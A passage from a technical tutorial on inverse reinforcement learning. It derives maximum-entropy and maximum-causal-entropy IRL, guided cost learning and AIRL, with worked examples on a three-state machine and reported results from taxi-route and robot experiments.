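subject to Σ P(τ) φ(τ) = φ̂ and Σ P(τ) = 1

Give the first constraint a list of multipliers w, one for each feature, and the second a multiplier η. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

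−log P(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) − η = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp( w·φ(τ) ) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp( w·φ(τ) )

The same steps produced the soft-optimal policy earlier, but for single actions instead of whole trajectories. If the reward is w·φ, then w·φ(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, so the multipliers can serve as reward weights. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

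### The same answer from maximum likelihood

The formula for P(τ) leaves w to be found. One way is to choose the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. Their average log probability is

L(w) = w·φ̂ − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ φ(τ) exp( w·φ(τ) ) / Z(w), which is the model's own expected feature totals. The gradient of L is therefore

∇L(w) = φ̂ − Σ P(τ) φ(τ)

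or observed feature counts minus expected ones. If taxi drivers use more interstate than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up. The gradient is zero exactly when the two sets of counts match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same weights. L is also concave, which means that it has no lesser peaks for an algorithm to get stuck on.

A finite record gives only an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations, so matching it exactly makes little sense. Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Dudík and Schapire showing that if the model has to match each feature count only to within a margin of error, the problem becomes maximum likelihood with an L1 penalty on the weights. Ng and Russell had added the same kind of penalty as a heuristic, but here the strength of the penalty on each weight follows from how uncertain that feature's count is.

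### The algorithm

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all to calculate the expected counts. Ziebart and colleagues instead work state by state, in three steps that repeat until the weights settle:

1. The backward pass computes a policy. Set Z(s) = 1 for every state, then repeatedly compute Z(s, a) = exp(R(s)) Σ P(s' | s, a) Z(s') and Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s, a). After N rounds, Z(s) is the total weight of all N-step trajectories that start in s, and the policy is π(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).
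2. The forward pass computes visit counts. Begin with the probabilities of the starting states, move them forward one step at a time using the policy and the dynamics, and add up the visits D(s) to each state.
3. The gradient step changes the weights by a small multiple of φ̂ − Σ D(s) φ(s).

With deterministic dynamics, taking the logarithm of the first step gives log Z(s) = log Σₐ exp( R(s) + log Z(s') ). This is the soft Bellman equation without discounting, so log Z(s) is the soft value of the state. Every change in the weights requires another backward pass, which amounts to solving a planning problem. A later section covers methods that avoid this.

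### Predicting taxi routes

Drivers' route choices are a natural test for a method that tolerates noise. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. The paper also reports its own survey of 21 students who drove regularly in the city. For the pair of endpoints the students knew best, no route received more than 8 votes under any of six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow.

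For the main study, 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh carried GPS receivers for 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. The researchers modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. Twenty-two features described each segment's road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Each trip had its own destination, where costs stopped, but all trips shared one set of weights. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers trained the model on 20% of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. To save time, they considered only a limited class of reasonably good paths during training.

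The researchers compared the maximum-entropy method with three alternatives. A time-based model predicted the fastest route from road speeds. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, searches for weights that make the demonstrated route clearly better than all others, much as Ng and Russell's program does. The third, an action-based model, was Boltzmann rationality, and the researchers tested both its most likely route and the route with the lowest learned cost.

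| Model | Average share of distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model's lead was statistically significant on every measure, but it was only about one percentage point on distance matched. The difference in log probability was more substantial. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model assigned a typical route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did.

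Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two probabilistic models with three equally good paths between two points. One path leaves the start on its own road, while the other two share a road and then fork. Boltzmann rationality splits the first choice evenly, because both roads lead to equally good outcomes, so the separate path gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. The difference matters for IRL because under Boltzmann rationality the best path is not always the most probable one. Equal thirds are not obviously right either, since a driver may well think of the two forking paths as one route if they differ by a single block.

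### Random outcomes and the gamble

Roads are deterministic in the taxi model, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Many other environments are not. For those, the 2008 paper multiplies the weight of each trajectory by the probability of its random outcomes:

P(τ) ∝ exp( w·φ(τ) ) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This looks harmless but can badly misjudge behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a soft-optimal agent takes it with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27. The trajectory formula gives something else:

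| Trajectory | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action, pays 1 | e¹ = 2.72 | 0.213 |
| Gamble, pays 3 | 0.5 × e³ = 10.04 | 0.785 |
| Gamble, pays −3 | 0.5 × e⁻³ = 0.02 | 0.002 |

According to this table, the agent gambles with probability 0.79 and wins about 400 times as often as it loses. No policy could produce these frequencies, because a coin toss decides the outcome. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the outcome probabilities inside the exponential, where a 50% chance becomes a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. The agent in the model can in effect give up 0.69 units of reward to guarantee a win. They give the example of a shortcut that has a 50% chance of ending in a state with a reward of −100. If the discount factor is small enough, the trajectory formula predicts that the agent takes the shortcut, even though a longer, safe path exists.

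The error also distorts inferred rewards. Suppose the reward is w times the payoff and the demonstrator is soft-optimal with w = 1. The demonstrator gambles 27% of the time and earns 0.73 on average. At w = 1, the trajectory formula predicts far larger winnings, so it matches the average of 0.73 when w is about 0.05 instead. A learner using the formula would infer that the demonstrator hardly cares about money.

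Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The version they were approximating first draws the outcome of every action, then applies the deterministic model to the resulting world. This would not have solved the problem. The agent would gamble 88% of the time in worlds where the coin will come up a win and 2% of the time in worlds where it will come up a loss. The average is 45%, and the agent's choice would depend on the result of a toss that has not happened yet.

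### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the method by changing which entropy it maximises. The agent learns the results of its actions one at a time, so the probability of each action should depend only on what it already knows. The causal entropy of a policy counts just the randomness in these choices:

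H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain results, even when the agent has no reason to prefer them. Maximising only the causal entropy avoids this.

The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy whose feature expectations μ(π) match the demonstrator's, μ̂. With multipliers w for the matching constraint, the quantity to maximise is

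H(π) + w·( μ(π) − μ̂ )

For fixed w, the last term w·μ̂ is a constant. What remains is the expected return under the reward w·φ plus an entropy bonus, which is the objective that defined soft-optimal behaviour. Its solution is therefore the soft-optimal policy, whose action values satisfy the soft Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')

The last term averages the soft values of the possible next states, which is the important change from 2008. The older backward pass averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm, so a small chance of a very good result can dominate. For the gamble, the new method gives 0 and the old one gives log(0.5e³ + 0.5e⁻³) = 2.31. The old method therefore predicts that the demonstrator will usually choose the gamble over a sure payment of 1, while the new one predicts that the demonstrator will usually take the payment.

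The remaining step is to find the weights. Substituting the best policy into the objective gives a function of w alone, g(w) = V(s₀) − w·μ̂, where s₀ is the starting state, and the right weights minimise g. The objective is linear in w for each policy, and g is the maximum of these linear functions, so g is convex. Gleave and Toyer note that the original problem, stated in terms of policies, generally is not. The gradient of g is μ(π) − μ̂, so gradient descent again moves the weights by observed minus expected feature counts.

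The link to maximum likelihood survives too. The log probability of a single action is its soft action value minus the soft value of the state:

log π(a | s) = w·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

If we discount these terms and sum them along the demonstrator's trajectories, each γE[V(s')] cancels on average with the −V(s) of the following step, as the potentials did in the proof for shaping. This leaves w·μ̂ − V(s₀), which is −g(w). The weights that minimise g therefore make the demonstrator's choices most probable, when later choices are given less weight according to the discount.

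The cancellation holds only on average, and Gleave and Toyer warn that a small sample may not follow the dynamics exactly. Suppose a demonstrator three times passes up a sure 1 for a gamble worth 0 on average, and happens to win every time. Feature matching uses the total winnings of 9, so it raises the weight on money. Maximizing the likelihood of the choices lowers the weight, because the demonstrator chose the option with the lower expected winnings each time, and the likelihood doesn't depend on how the gambles turned out.

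In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart applied the method to the taxi data, several weeks of recordings of people walking indoors, and multi-player games with random events.

### What the older algorithm computes

The 2008 model remained in use, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye gave it a firmer derivation in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Let q(τ) be the product of the outcome probabilities along a trajectory τ. They prove that, of all distributions P that match the demonstrator's feature counts, the 2008 distribution is the closest to q, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(τ) log( P(τ) / q(τ) ).

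If P comes from a policy, the outcome probabilities in P(τ) / q(τ) cancel and only the action probabilities remain. The divergence is then the negative of the undiscounted causal entropy. So the causal method solves the same problem as the 2008 method, but searches only over distributions that a policy can produce.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms, and the online implementations that follow them, only approximate the expected counts that the 2008 model requires. Ziebart confirmed this to them. The counts are approximate because the two passes treat random outcomes differently. The backward pass follows the 2008 model, which makes outcomes that lead to rewarding states more likely than they really are, but the forward pass uses the real transition probabilities.

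Their counterexample is an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. Suppose the three-state machine works this way. The forward pass gives each state a third of the visits, whatever the rewards are. But the 2008 model, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and no discounting, puts the agent in C 67% of the time. The exact algorithm gets this number by combining, for each state and time step, the total weight of the partial trajectories that lead there with the total weight of all the ways to continue.

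On FrozenLake, a standard problem with 16 squares of slippery ice, the exact algorithm had an average inverse learning error of 55.2 with 50 demonstrations, against 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for a revision from 2010. It also gave the demonstrations a higher log-likelihood, −133 against −336 and −365.

These results favour exact over approximate computation of the 2008 model, but they do not support the model itself when outcomes are random. On the broken machine, each state would really receive a third of the visits, and the exact algorithm's figure of 67% is impossible. Snoswell and colleagues did not include maximum causal entropy in the comparison. The optimal policy on FrozenLake reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts, and the exact algorithm's error fell to zero only when the researchers removed the failed attempts from the demonstrations. This may reflect the model's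 tendency to overestimate the chance of lucky outcomes.

They also repeated the taxi study with data from Porto, using 19,359 routes on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm matched only about a tenth as much of the distance as predicting the shortest route did. A likely cause is that the 2008 algorithm assumes all routes have the same length, while these ranged from 5 to 400 segments. Random outcomes can't explain the failure, because the road network is deterministic.

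### Rewards from neural networks

A weighted sum of features can't represent every reward. A driver may like wide roads only when they are also quiet, and a weighted sum can represent that preference only if someone has included "wide and quiet" as a feature. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward.

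Little else has to change, because the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a state's reward is the number of observed visits minus the number of expected visits. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure for neural networks, then computes how each network parameter affects that reward. A network with one linear layer reproduces the original method. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite the 2008 paper, but their algorithm averages the values of next states, as the causal version does.

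The tests used grids where the demonstrator took a random action 30% of the time. One benchmark, Objectworld, scatters coloured objects on a 32 × 32 grid. The reward is positive near objects of two particular colours, negative near the first colour only and zero elsewhere. The linear model captured this pattern poorly. The neural network did about as well as the best existing method, which used Gaussian processes (a flexible statistical technique for fitting curves), but needed more demonstrations to do so.

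Wulfmeier and colleagues designed a second benchmark, Binaryworld, to be harder. Every square is red or blue. A square's reward is positive if exactly four squares in the 3 × 3 block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so the reward is hard to predict from the color of any single square. The network learned the rule, but the Gaussian-process method assigned wrong rewards to patterns it had not seen, because it assumes that similar patterns have similar rewards.

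Gleave and Toyer point out that with a non-linear reward, the method can no longer be justified as maximizing entropy while matching features, though it still seems to work well in practice. It can still be interpreted as maximizing likelihood, but the likelihood is generally no longer concave in the network's parameters, so training may stop at a local maximum below the global one.

### The same estimator in economics

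Economists had arrived at the same method in a different way more than twenty years earlier. Their dynamic discrete choice models use the private random shocks described above, which can produce the same choice probabilities as an entropy bonus. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) show that the two fields' estimation methods also match.

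John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, published in 1987, solves the agent's planning problem for the current parameters in an inner loop and adjusts those parameters in an outer loop to make the observed choices more likely. Sanghvi and colleagues show that the gradient of this likelihood is the expected reward derivatives under the demonstrator minus those under the model. When the reward is linear in features, the gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected feature counts. They conclude that Rust's algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL are equivalent.

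The two derivations give the same choice probabilities but different explanations for why a driver sometimes takes a slow road. In Rust's model, she has a private reason for doing so that day, while in the usual reading of the entropy model, she made a mistake. This matters when using the inferred reward to give advice, because only a driver who made a mistake would be better off on the faster road.

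### The answer for the three-state machine

On the machine, a soft-optimal demonstrator presses the button for state x with probability proportional to exp( 0.5 × R(x) ). Comparing two buttons removes the unknown scaling factor:

log( π(b) / π(a) ) = 0.5 × ( R(B) − R(A) )

Press rates of 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506 for a, b and c give log-odds of 0.5 for b against a and 1 for c against a. Dividing these by the discount factor of 0.5 gives reward gaps of 1 and 2, the true values. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the press rates, so (0, 1, 2) and (7, 8, 9) fit equally well. Linear programming, which assumes the demonstrator always presses c, returned (0, 0, 1) or (−1, −1, 1) and could not distinguish A from B.

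The gradient algorithm reaches the same answer in small steps. An agent that starts in A always makes a discounted total of 2 visits, the first of them in A. With all weights at zero, the model gives each button a probability of one third, so the expected visit counts are (1.333, 0.333, 0.333). The observed counts are (1.186, 0.307, 0.506), so the first gradient is (−0.147, −0.026, 0.173), which raises the weight on C and lowers the weight on A more than the weight on B. Because the total number of visits is fixed, the changes to the weights always sum to zero, and the weights end at (−1, 0, 1), the true reward minus 1 in every state.

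Exact recovery requires knowing the press rates, the discount factor and α. If the rates were estimated from 1,000 recorded presses, each of the two gaps would have a standard error of nearly 0.2. A learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.9 would find gaps of 0.56 and 1.11. A demonstrator with α = 2 and rewards twice as large would press the buttons at the same rates, so the presses determine rewards only relative to α, the demonstrator's randomness. The reward must also depend only on the state, because shaped rewards would fit the same presses, as a later section explains.

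If the demonstrator never errs and every recorded press is c, widening the reward gap between C and the other states always makes the record more probable. The likelihood then has no maximum, and the weights grow without limit. An L1 penalty prevents this growth. Subtracting 0.1 per unit of reward from the average log-likelihood of a press gives estimated rewards of (0, 0, 4.16). A and B are tied, as they were in the linear program, because the demonstrations contain nothing to distinguish them in either case.

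### The case for modelling noisy choices

Maximum entropy is attractive in practice because it gives one well-defined likelihood. For any reward, the model assigns a probability to any record of behaviour, so a researcher can compare two models on held-out data or combine the reward with other unknowns. Ziebart and colleagues used this to predict a taxi's destination. They started with a prior probability for each of five destinations, calculated how probable the route so far would be if the driver were heading for each one, and applied Bayes' theorem. A driver going west was very unlikely to be heading for any of the three eastern destinations. A linear program that returns only a reward does not provide these probabilities.

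The method also works with imperfect demonstrators without modification. Under the soft-optimal model, a few odd choices shift the reward weights only slightly. Maximum margin planning has difficulty when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart and colleagues say this happens often, either because people make mistakes or because something that matters to them is missing from the model.

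Errors can even help, by showing how the demonstrator ranks the less preferred options. Suppose that in 1,000 presses the machine's demonstrator presses c 990 times, b 8 times and a twice. The log-odds put C above B by 9.6 and B above A by 2.8. The second number is rough because there are so few slips, but it still ranks B above A, so an agent that had to manage without button c could choose b. This works only if mistakes with better outcomes are more common. If button a is right next to button c and most of the slips land on it, the same calculation will rank A above B, however much the demonstrator prefers B.

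## Adversarial learning: the reward is trained as part of a classifier

Adversarial methods train a policy to imitate the demonstrator and, at the same time, a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The reward is one component of the classifier. These methods keep the maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator and aim to make it usable when its normalising sum cannot be computed.

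### The sum that nobody can compute

To predict behavior from the current reward, a maximum-entropy learner needs Z = Σ exp R(τ), summed over every possible trajectory τ, where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The backward pass can compute Z only in small problems with known dynamics. A robot arm with seven joints has infinitely many states, and nobody can write down exactly how a plate will move when it touches a dish rack.

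Importance sampling estimates the sum from examples. Take any distribution q that can generate trajectories, and rewrite the sum as an average:

Z = Σ q(τ) × exp R(τ) / q(τ) = E[ exp R(τ) / q(τ) ], with τ drawn from q

The learner runs some policy, computes the ratio for each trajectory and averages the ratios. It doesn't need to know the dynamics, because the probabilities of any random outcomes appear in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancel.

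The choice of q matters a great deal. For example, for a single press on the three-state machine, the soft-optimal weights of the three buttons are 1, 1.649 and 2.718, which sum to 5.367. The table gives the ratio for each button under three samplers.

| Sampler's press rates (a, b, c) | Ratio for a | Ratio for b | Ratio for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.00 | 4.95 | 8.15 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.02 | 164.9 | 271.8 |
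| 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 | 5.37 | 5.37 | 5.37 |

The average is 5.367 in every row. But about two-thirds of the time, 20 presses from the second sampler all land on button a, and the estimate is then 1.02. The third sampler gives the right answer from a single press, but it is the soft-optimal policy, which the learner could not compute.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, deal with this by improving the sampler as training goes on. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) Their algorithm repeats three steps:

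1. Run the current policy and add the resulting trajectories to a store.
2. Change the reward network to raise the reward of the demonstrations and lower that of the stored trajectories, weighting each stored trajectory by its importance ratio.
3. Improve the policy slightly on the new reward plus an entropy bonus, with a limit on how far it can move in one round.

For each new reward, the policy only has to be good enough to produce useful samples, because the ratios correct for the difference between this policy and the soft-optimal one. Gleave and Toyer note that a few steps of reinforcement learning per round can be enough. They also point out that the method is based on the 2008 version of maximum entropy, so it is well founded only when the dynamics are deterministic.

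With small batches, the objective often grew without bound unless the researchers added demonstrations to the stored samples. The ratios for those demonstrations require the demonstrator's trajectory probabilities, which are unknown, so the researchers estimated them by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to the demonstrations. They also penalised rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory and, for tasks with a goal, rewards that fail to rise as the demonstration proceeds. The second penalty assumes that the demonstrator makes steady progress.

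Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning in simulation and on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People guided the robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack, for which a hand-written cost had produced a motion fast enough to crack a plate. The other was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate with a camera. Relative entropy IRL, an earlier method whose sampler does not adapt, never placed the plate successfully and poured successfully 10% of the time. Guided cost learning placed the plate successfully every time and poured successfully 84.7% of the time. When its cost was a simple function of the inputs instead of a neural network, it never poured successfully.

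These figures are for the policy trained alongside the reward. When the researchers froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it, the plate task still succeeded every time, but the success rate for pouring fell to 34%. They concluded that for complex motions the learned cost function tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggested that a user could keep the policy and discard the cost function. The local fit is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know the reward as well as have a working policy.

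### The link to generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given sample is real. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator is D = p / (p + q).

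For images, both densities are usually unknown, and the discriminator has to learn their ratio. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, consider a generator that is a policy. A policy assigns a known probability to everything it does, so q can go straight into the formula:

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / ( exp f(τ) + q(τ) ), with f(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

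The learner trains the reward R and treats log Z as another trainable parameter. The discriminator is optimal when exp f(τ) equals the demonstrator's trajectory density p(τ), regardless of the policy.

Finn and colleagues prove that training this GAN is the same as guided cost learning. The discriminator maximises the average of log D on demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) on the policy's trajectories. Write ∇f for the derivative of f with respect to the network's parameters. The gradient of this objective is

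E_p[ (1 − D) ∇f ] − E_q[ D ∇f ] = E_p[ ∇f ] − E_μ[ exp f / (½ exp f + ½ q) × ∇f ]

where μ is an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy trajectories. The first term on the right is what the demonstrator did. The second is what the model predicts, estimated by importance sampling from the mixture. This is the maximum-entropy gradient again, observed minus expected. Setting the derivative for log Z to zero gives the importance-sampling estimate of Z. And if the policy maximises log D − log(1 − D), its objective works out as f − log q, or reward plus entropy, which is how guided cost learning trains its sampler.

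The equivalence depends on one approximation. The true density of the mixture is ½p + ½q, but p is unknown, so the formula replaces it with the current model, exp f. *f-IRL* (2020), which introduces a rival method, argues that such biased weights may lead the GAN version and its successor to optimise a different objective than claimed. The bias disappears when exp f equals p, so if training reaches that point, the bias affects the intermediate updates more than the final result.

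### One step at a time

The 2016 equivalence was a theoretical result without experiments. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine tested it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that it worked badly. A discriminator that judges whole trajectories has few examples to learn from and easily overfits them. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the high variance of trajectory-level training as the reason for moving to single steps.

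Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies state-action pairs instead:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

The policy's reward is again log D − log(1 − D). Since D / (1 − D) = exp f / π, this simplifies to

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Averaged over the policy's own actions, −log π is its entropy. The policy is therefore solving the soft-optimal problem with f as the reward. (One equation in the background section of the AIRL paper has the sign of this reward reversed, but the algorithm and the appendix have it right.)

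Training starts with any policy and repeats four steps:

1. Collect trajectories by running the policy.
2. Train the discriminator, by ordinary logistic regression, to separate the demonstrator's steps from the policy's.
3. Compute the reward f − log π from the discriminator.
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

Fu and colleagues also kept the policy's samples from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples. Otherwise the reward network tends to stop penalizing the mistakes of earlier policies, and the final reward is hard to use for training a new policy from scratch.

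On the three-state machine, the loop can be followed by hand if both parts train to completion in every round. The best discriminator compares how often each pair occurs under the demonstrator and under the policy. Write π_E for the demonstrator's policy, and d_E(s) and d_π(s) for the discounted visits that the demonstrator and the current policy make to s. Then

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

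Starting in A with a policy that presses buttons at random, the press rates develop as follows.

| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.269 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.296 | 0.519 |
| Demonstrator | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |

The random policy visits C too rarely, so being in C is evidence that a sample came from the demonstrator, and f includes a bonus of 0.42 there. This bonus leads the next policy to visit C too often. The bonus then becomes a penalty, and the policy visits C less often. Each round more than halves the error in the rate for c.

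The visit ratio in f is a side effect of classifying single steps. The best f for whole trajectories did not depend on the policy, but for single steps it changes whenever the policy does and settles only when the policy's visits match the demonstrator's. According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), an optimal discriminator makes the policy's reward the log ratio of the demonstrator's occupancy to the policy's, so AIRL moves the policy's occupancy toward the demonstrator's. This describes small policy updates well, but a policy trained to completion against an outdated ratio overshoots, as it does in the table.

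### What the unrestricted reward becomes

Suppose the loop settles and the policy matches the demonstrator. No classifier can then do better than guess, so D is ½ for every pair. The formula for D gives exp f(s, a) = π_E(a | s), and therefore

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The second equality holds by the definition of a soft-optimal demonstrator, so AIRL's f is the soft advantage of each action under the true reward. Kang notes that this result relies on two idealisations, that the policy has fully converged to the demonstrator's and that the discriminator network can represent the best classifier. AIRL's discriminator retains information about the reward only because π is filled in. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a closely related method covered in the next section, uses an ordinary discriminator, which outputs ½ everywhere under the same assumptions, so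 no reward can be recovered from it.

For the machine, the values are:

| Button | Demonstrator's press rate | f, in every state | True reward of the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.186 | −1.68 | 0 |
| b | 0.307 | −1.18 | 1 |
| c | 0.506 | −0.68 | 2 |

These are the soft action values in A from the first section minus the soft value of A, 3.36. They rank the buttons correctly, but they depend only on which button the agent presses, whereas the true reward depends on where the agent is. The gaps are also half as large because the discount factor is 0.5. Maximum entropy recovered the true gaps of 1 and 2 from the same press rates because it could assign rewards only to states.

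An agent that receives f as its reward has no reason to plan ahead, because every state has the same soft value. The exponentials of the three values of f add up to 1, so the soft value is always log 1 = 0. The agent's best policy is to press each button with probability exp f, exactly as the demonstrator did. Fu and colleagues call this a heavily entangled reward, because it scores each action by what the optimal policy would do in the training environment. It is in effect the logarithm of the policy. If the demonstrator always presses c, the reward breaks down, because the values for a and b are log 0, or minus infinity.

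### Testing the gradient argument

The advantage result concerns the end of training. For the way there, the appendix of the AIRL paper offers a separate argument, that the discriminator's gradient matches the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL. The matching term is the model's prediction, which for single steps is

E_μ[ exp f(s, a) / ( ½ exp f(s, a) + ½ π(a | s) ) × ∇f(s, a) ]

Fu and colleagues multiply the numerator and denominator of the fraction by d_π(s), the policy's visits to the state. They treat the new numerator, d_π(s) exp f(s, a), as the expected count of the pair (s, a) under the maximum-entropy model. But that expected count is the number of visits to s under the soft-optimal policy for f, multiplied by that policy's probability of choosing a in s.

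The visit counts agree only once π is optimal for the current reward, as the appendix states. In practice, the policy is trained for a few steps on the latest f before the discriminator changes f again, so this condition generally fails throughout training.

An optimal policy is not sufficient, because the formula uses exp f(s, a) as the probability of action a. Under the soft-optimal policy for f, that probability is exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), with Q and V calculated from f, and the two are equal only if f is already an advantage. Gleave and Toyer state this assumption explicitly in their version of the proof. They show that when both conditions hold, and the environment is deterministic and without discounting, the discriminator's gradient is exactly half the maximum-entropy gradient.

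The machine shows what can go wrong without the second condition. Let f be the true reward, 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C, and let the policy be soft-optimal for it, and so identical to the demonstrator's. A maximum-entropy learner would stop here, since observed and expected visits agree. Since the policies are identical, the discriminator should output ½ everywhere. But in A, exp f is 1, and the formula gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.76 and 0.66 that presses of a, b and c came from the demonstrator. Logistic regression corrects this by lowering f, with a gradient of −0.54 for state A, −0.23 for B and −0.46 for C. Because these reductions are unequal, they move a correct reward away from the truth, whereas lowering f equally in every state would do no harm.

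The problem arises because AIRL uses f both as the reward that the policy maximises and as the log probability of the demonstrator's action. Most rewards cannot fill both roles, although an advantage can. Gleave and Toyer add that f is not guaranteed to be an advantage at any point during training. They treat their theorem as an intuition for why AIRL often works and state that it does not prove convergence. The original appendix does not prove convergence either, and it supports claims about where training ends much better than claims about how training gets there.

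### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get a more useful reward out of the classifier, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. The idea is that h should absorb everything in f that comes from planning ahead, leaving the reward itself in g. (They also allow g to depend on the action, but then nothing stops g from absorbing the shaping as well.)

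What g and h should become follows from the advantage result. In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, the advantage of moving from s to s' is

A(s, a) = R(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

Comparing the two lines suggests that g becomes the true reward and h the soft value function, each up to a constant. On the machine, g would be (0, 1, 2) and h would be (3.36, 4.36, 5.36). This gives f = 0 + 0.5 × 5.36 − 3.36 = −0.68 for pressing c in A and f = 2 + 0.5 × 3.36 − 5.36 = −1.68 for pressing a in C, which match the earlier table. Adding 1 to every value of h lowers f by 0.5, and adding 0.5 to every value of g cancels that change, so the data can't determine the constants.

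The split also removes the conflict in the machine example, because f can now be an advantage while g is a state-only reward. But comparing the two lines works only if each action has a single outcome. Suppose button b sometimes led to C by mistake. The function f depends only on the agent's start and end states, so it would give a press of b that reached C the same value as a press of c, although the two buttons have different advantages. In such cases, Fu and colleagues treat f as a noisy, single-sample estimate of the advantage, while Gleave and Toyer note that the advantage may not equal any function of the two states. They also stress that AIRL may never reach the global optimum that the result assumes.

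### Early imitation results

The original AIRL experiments, from 2017, included a comparison of algorithms on four simulated control tasks. The learner was tested in the same environment as the demonstrations, so these results do not test whether the reward transfers. Each algorithm received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better. "GAN version of guided cost learning" is the method that uses the trajectory-level discriminator.

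| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN version of guided cost learning | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL each scored higher on two of the four tasks, and Fu and colleagues call the difference between them negligible. With five runs and no measure of spread in the published table, the results can't support a much stronger conclusion. The comparison mattered at the time because many researchers thought that learning a policy by way of a reward was inefficient, and here it reduced performance little or not at all. The trajectory-level version failed on every task except Pendulum, the simplest.

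The state-only reward was nearly as good on three tasks but scored less than half as much on Half-Cheetah, in which a two-legged simulated animal runs forwards. The paper's score for a random policy on that task is 988.4, which would be better than state-only AIRL's. The figure may be missing a minus sign, since random policies score below zero on the other three tasks.

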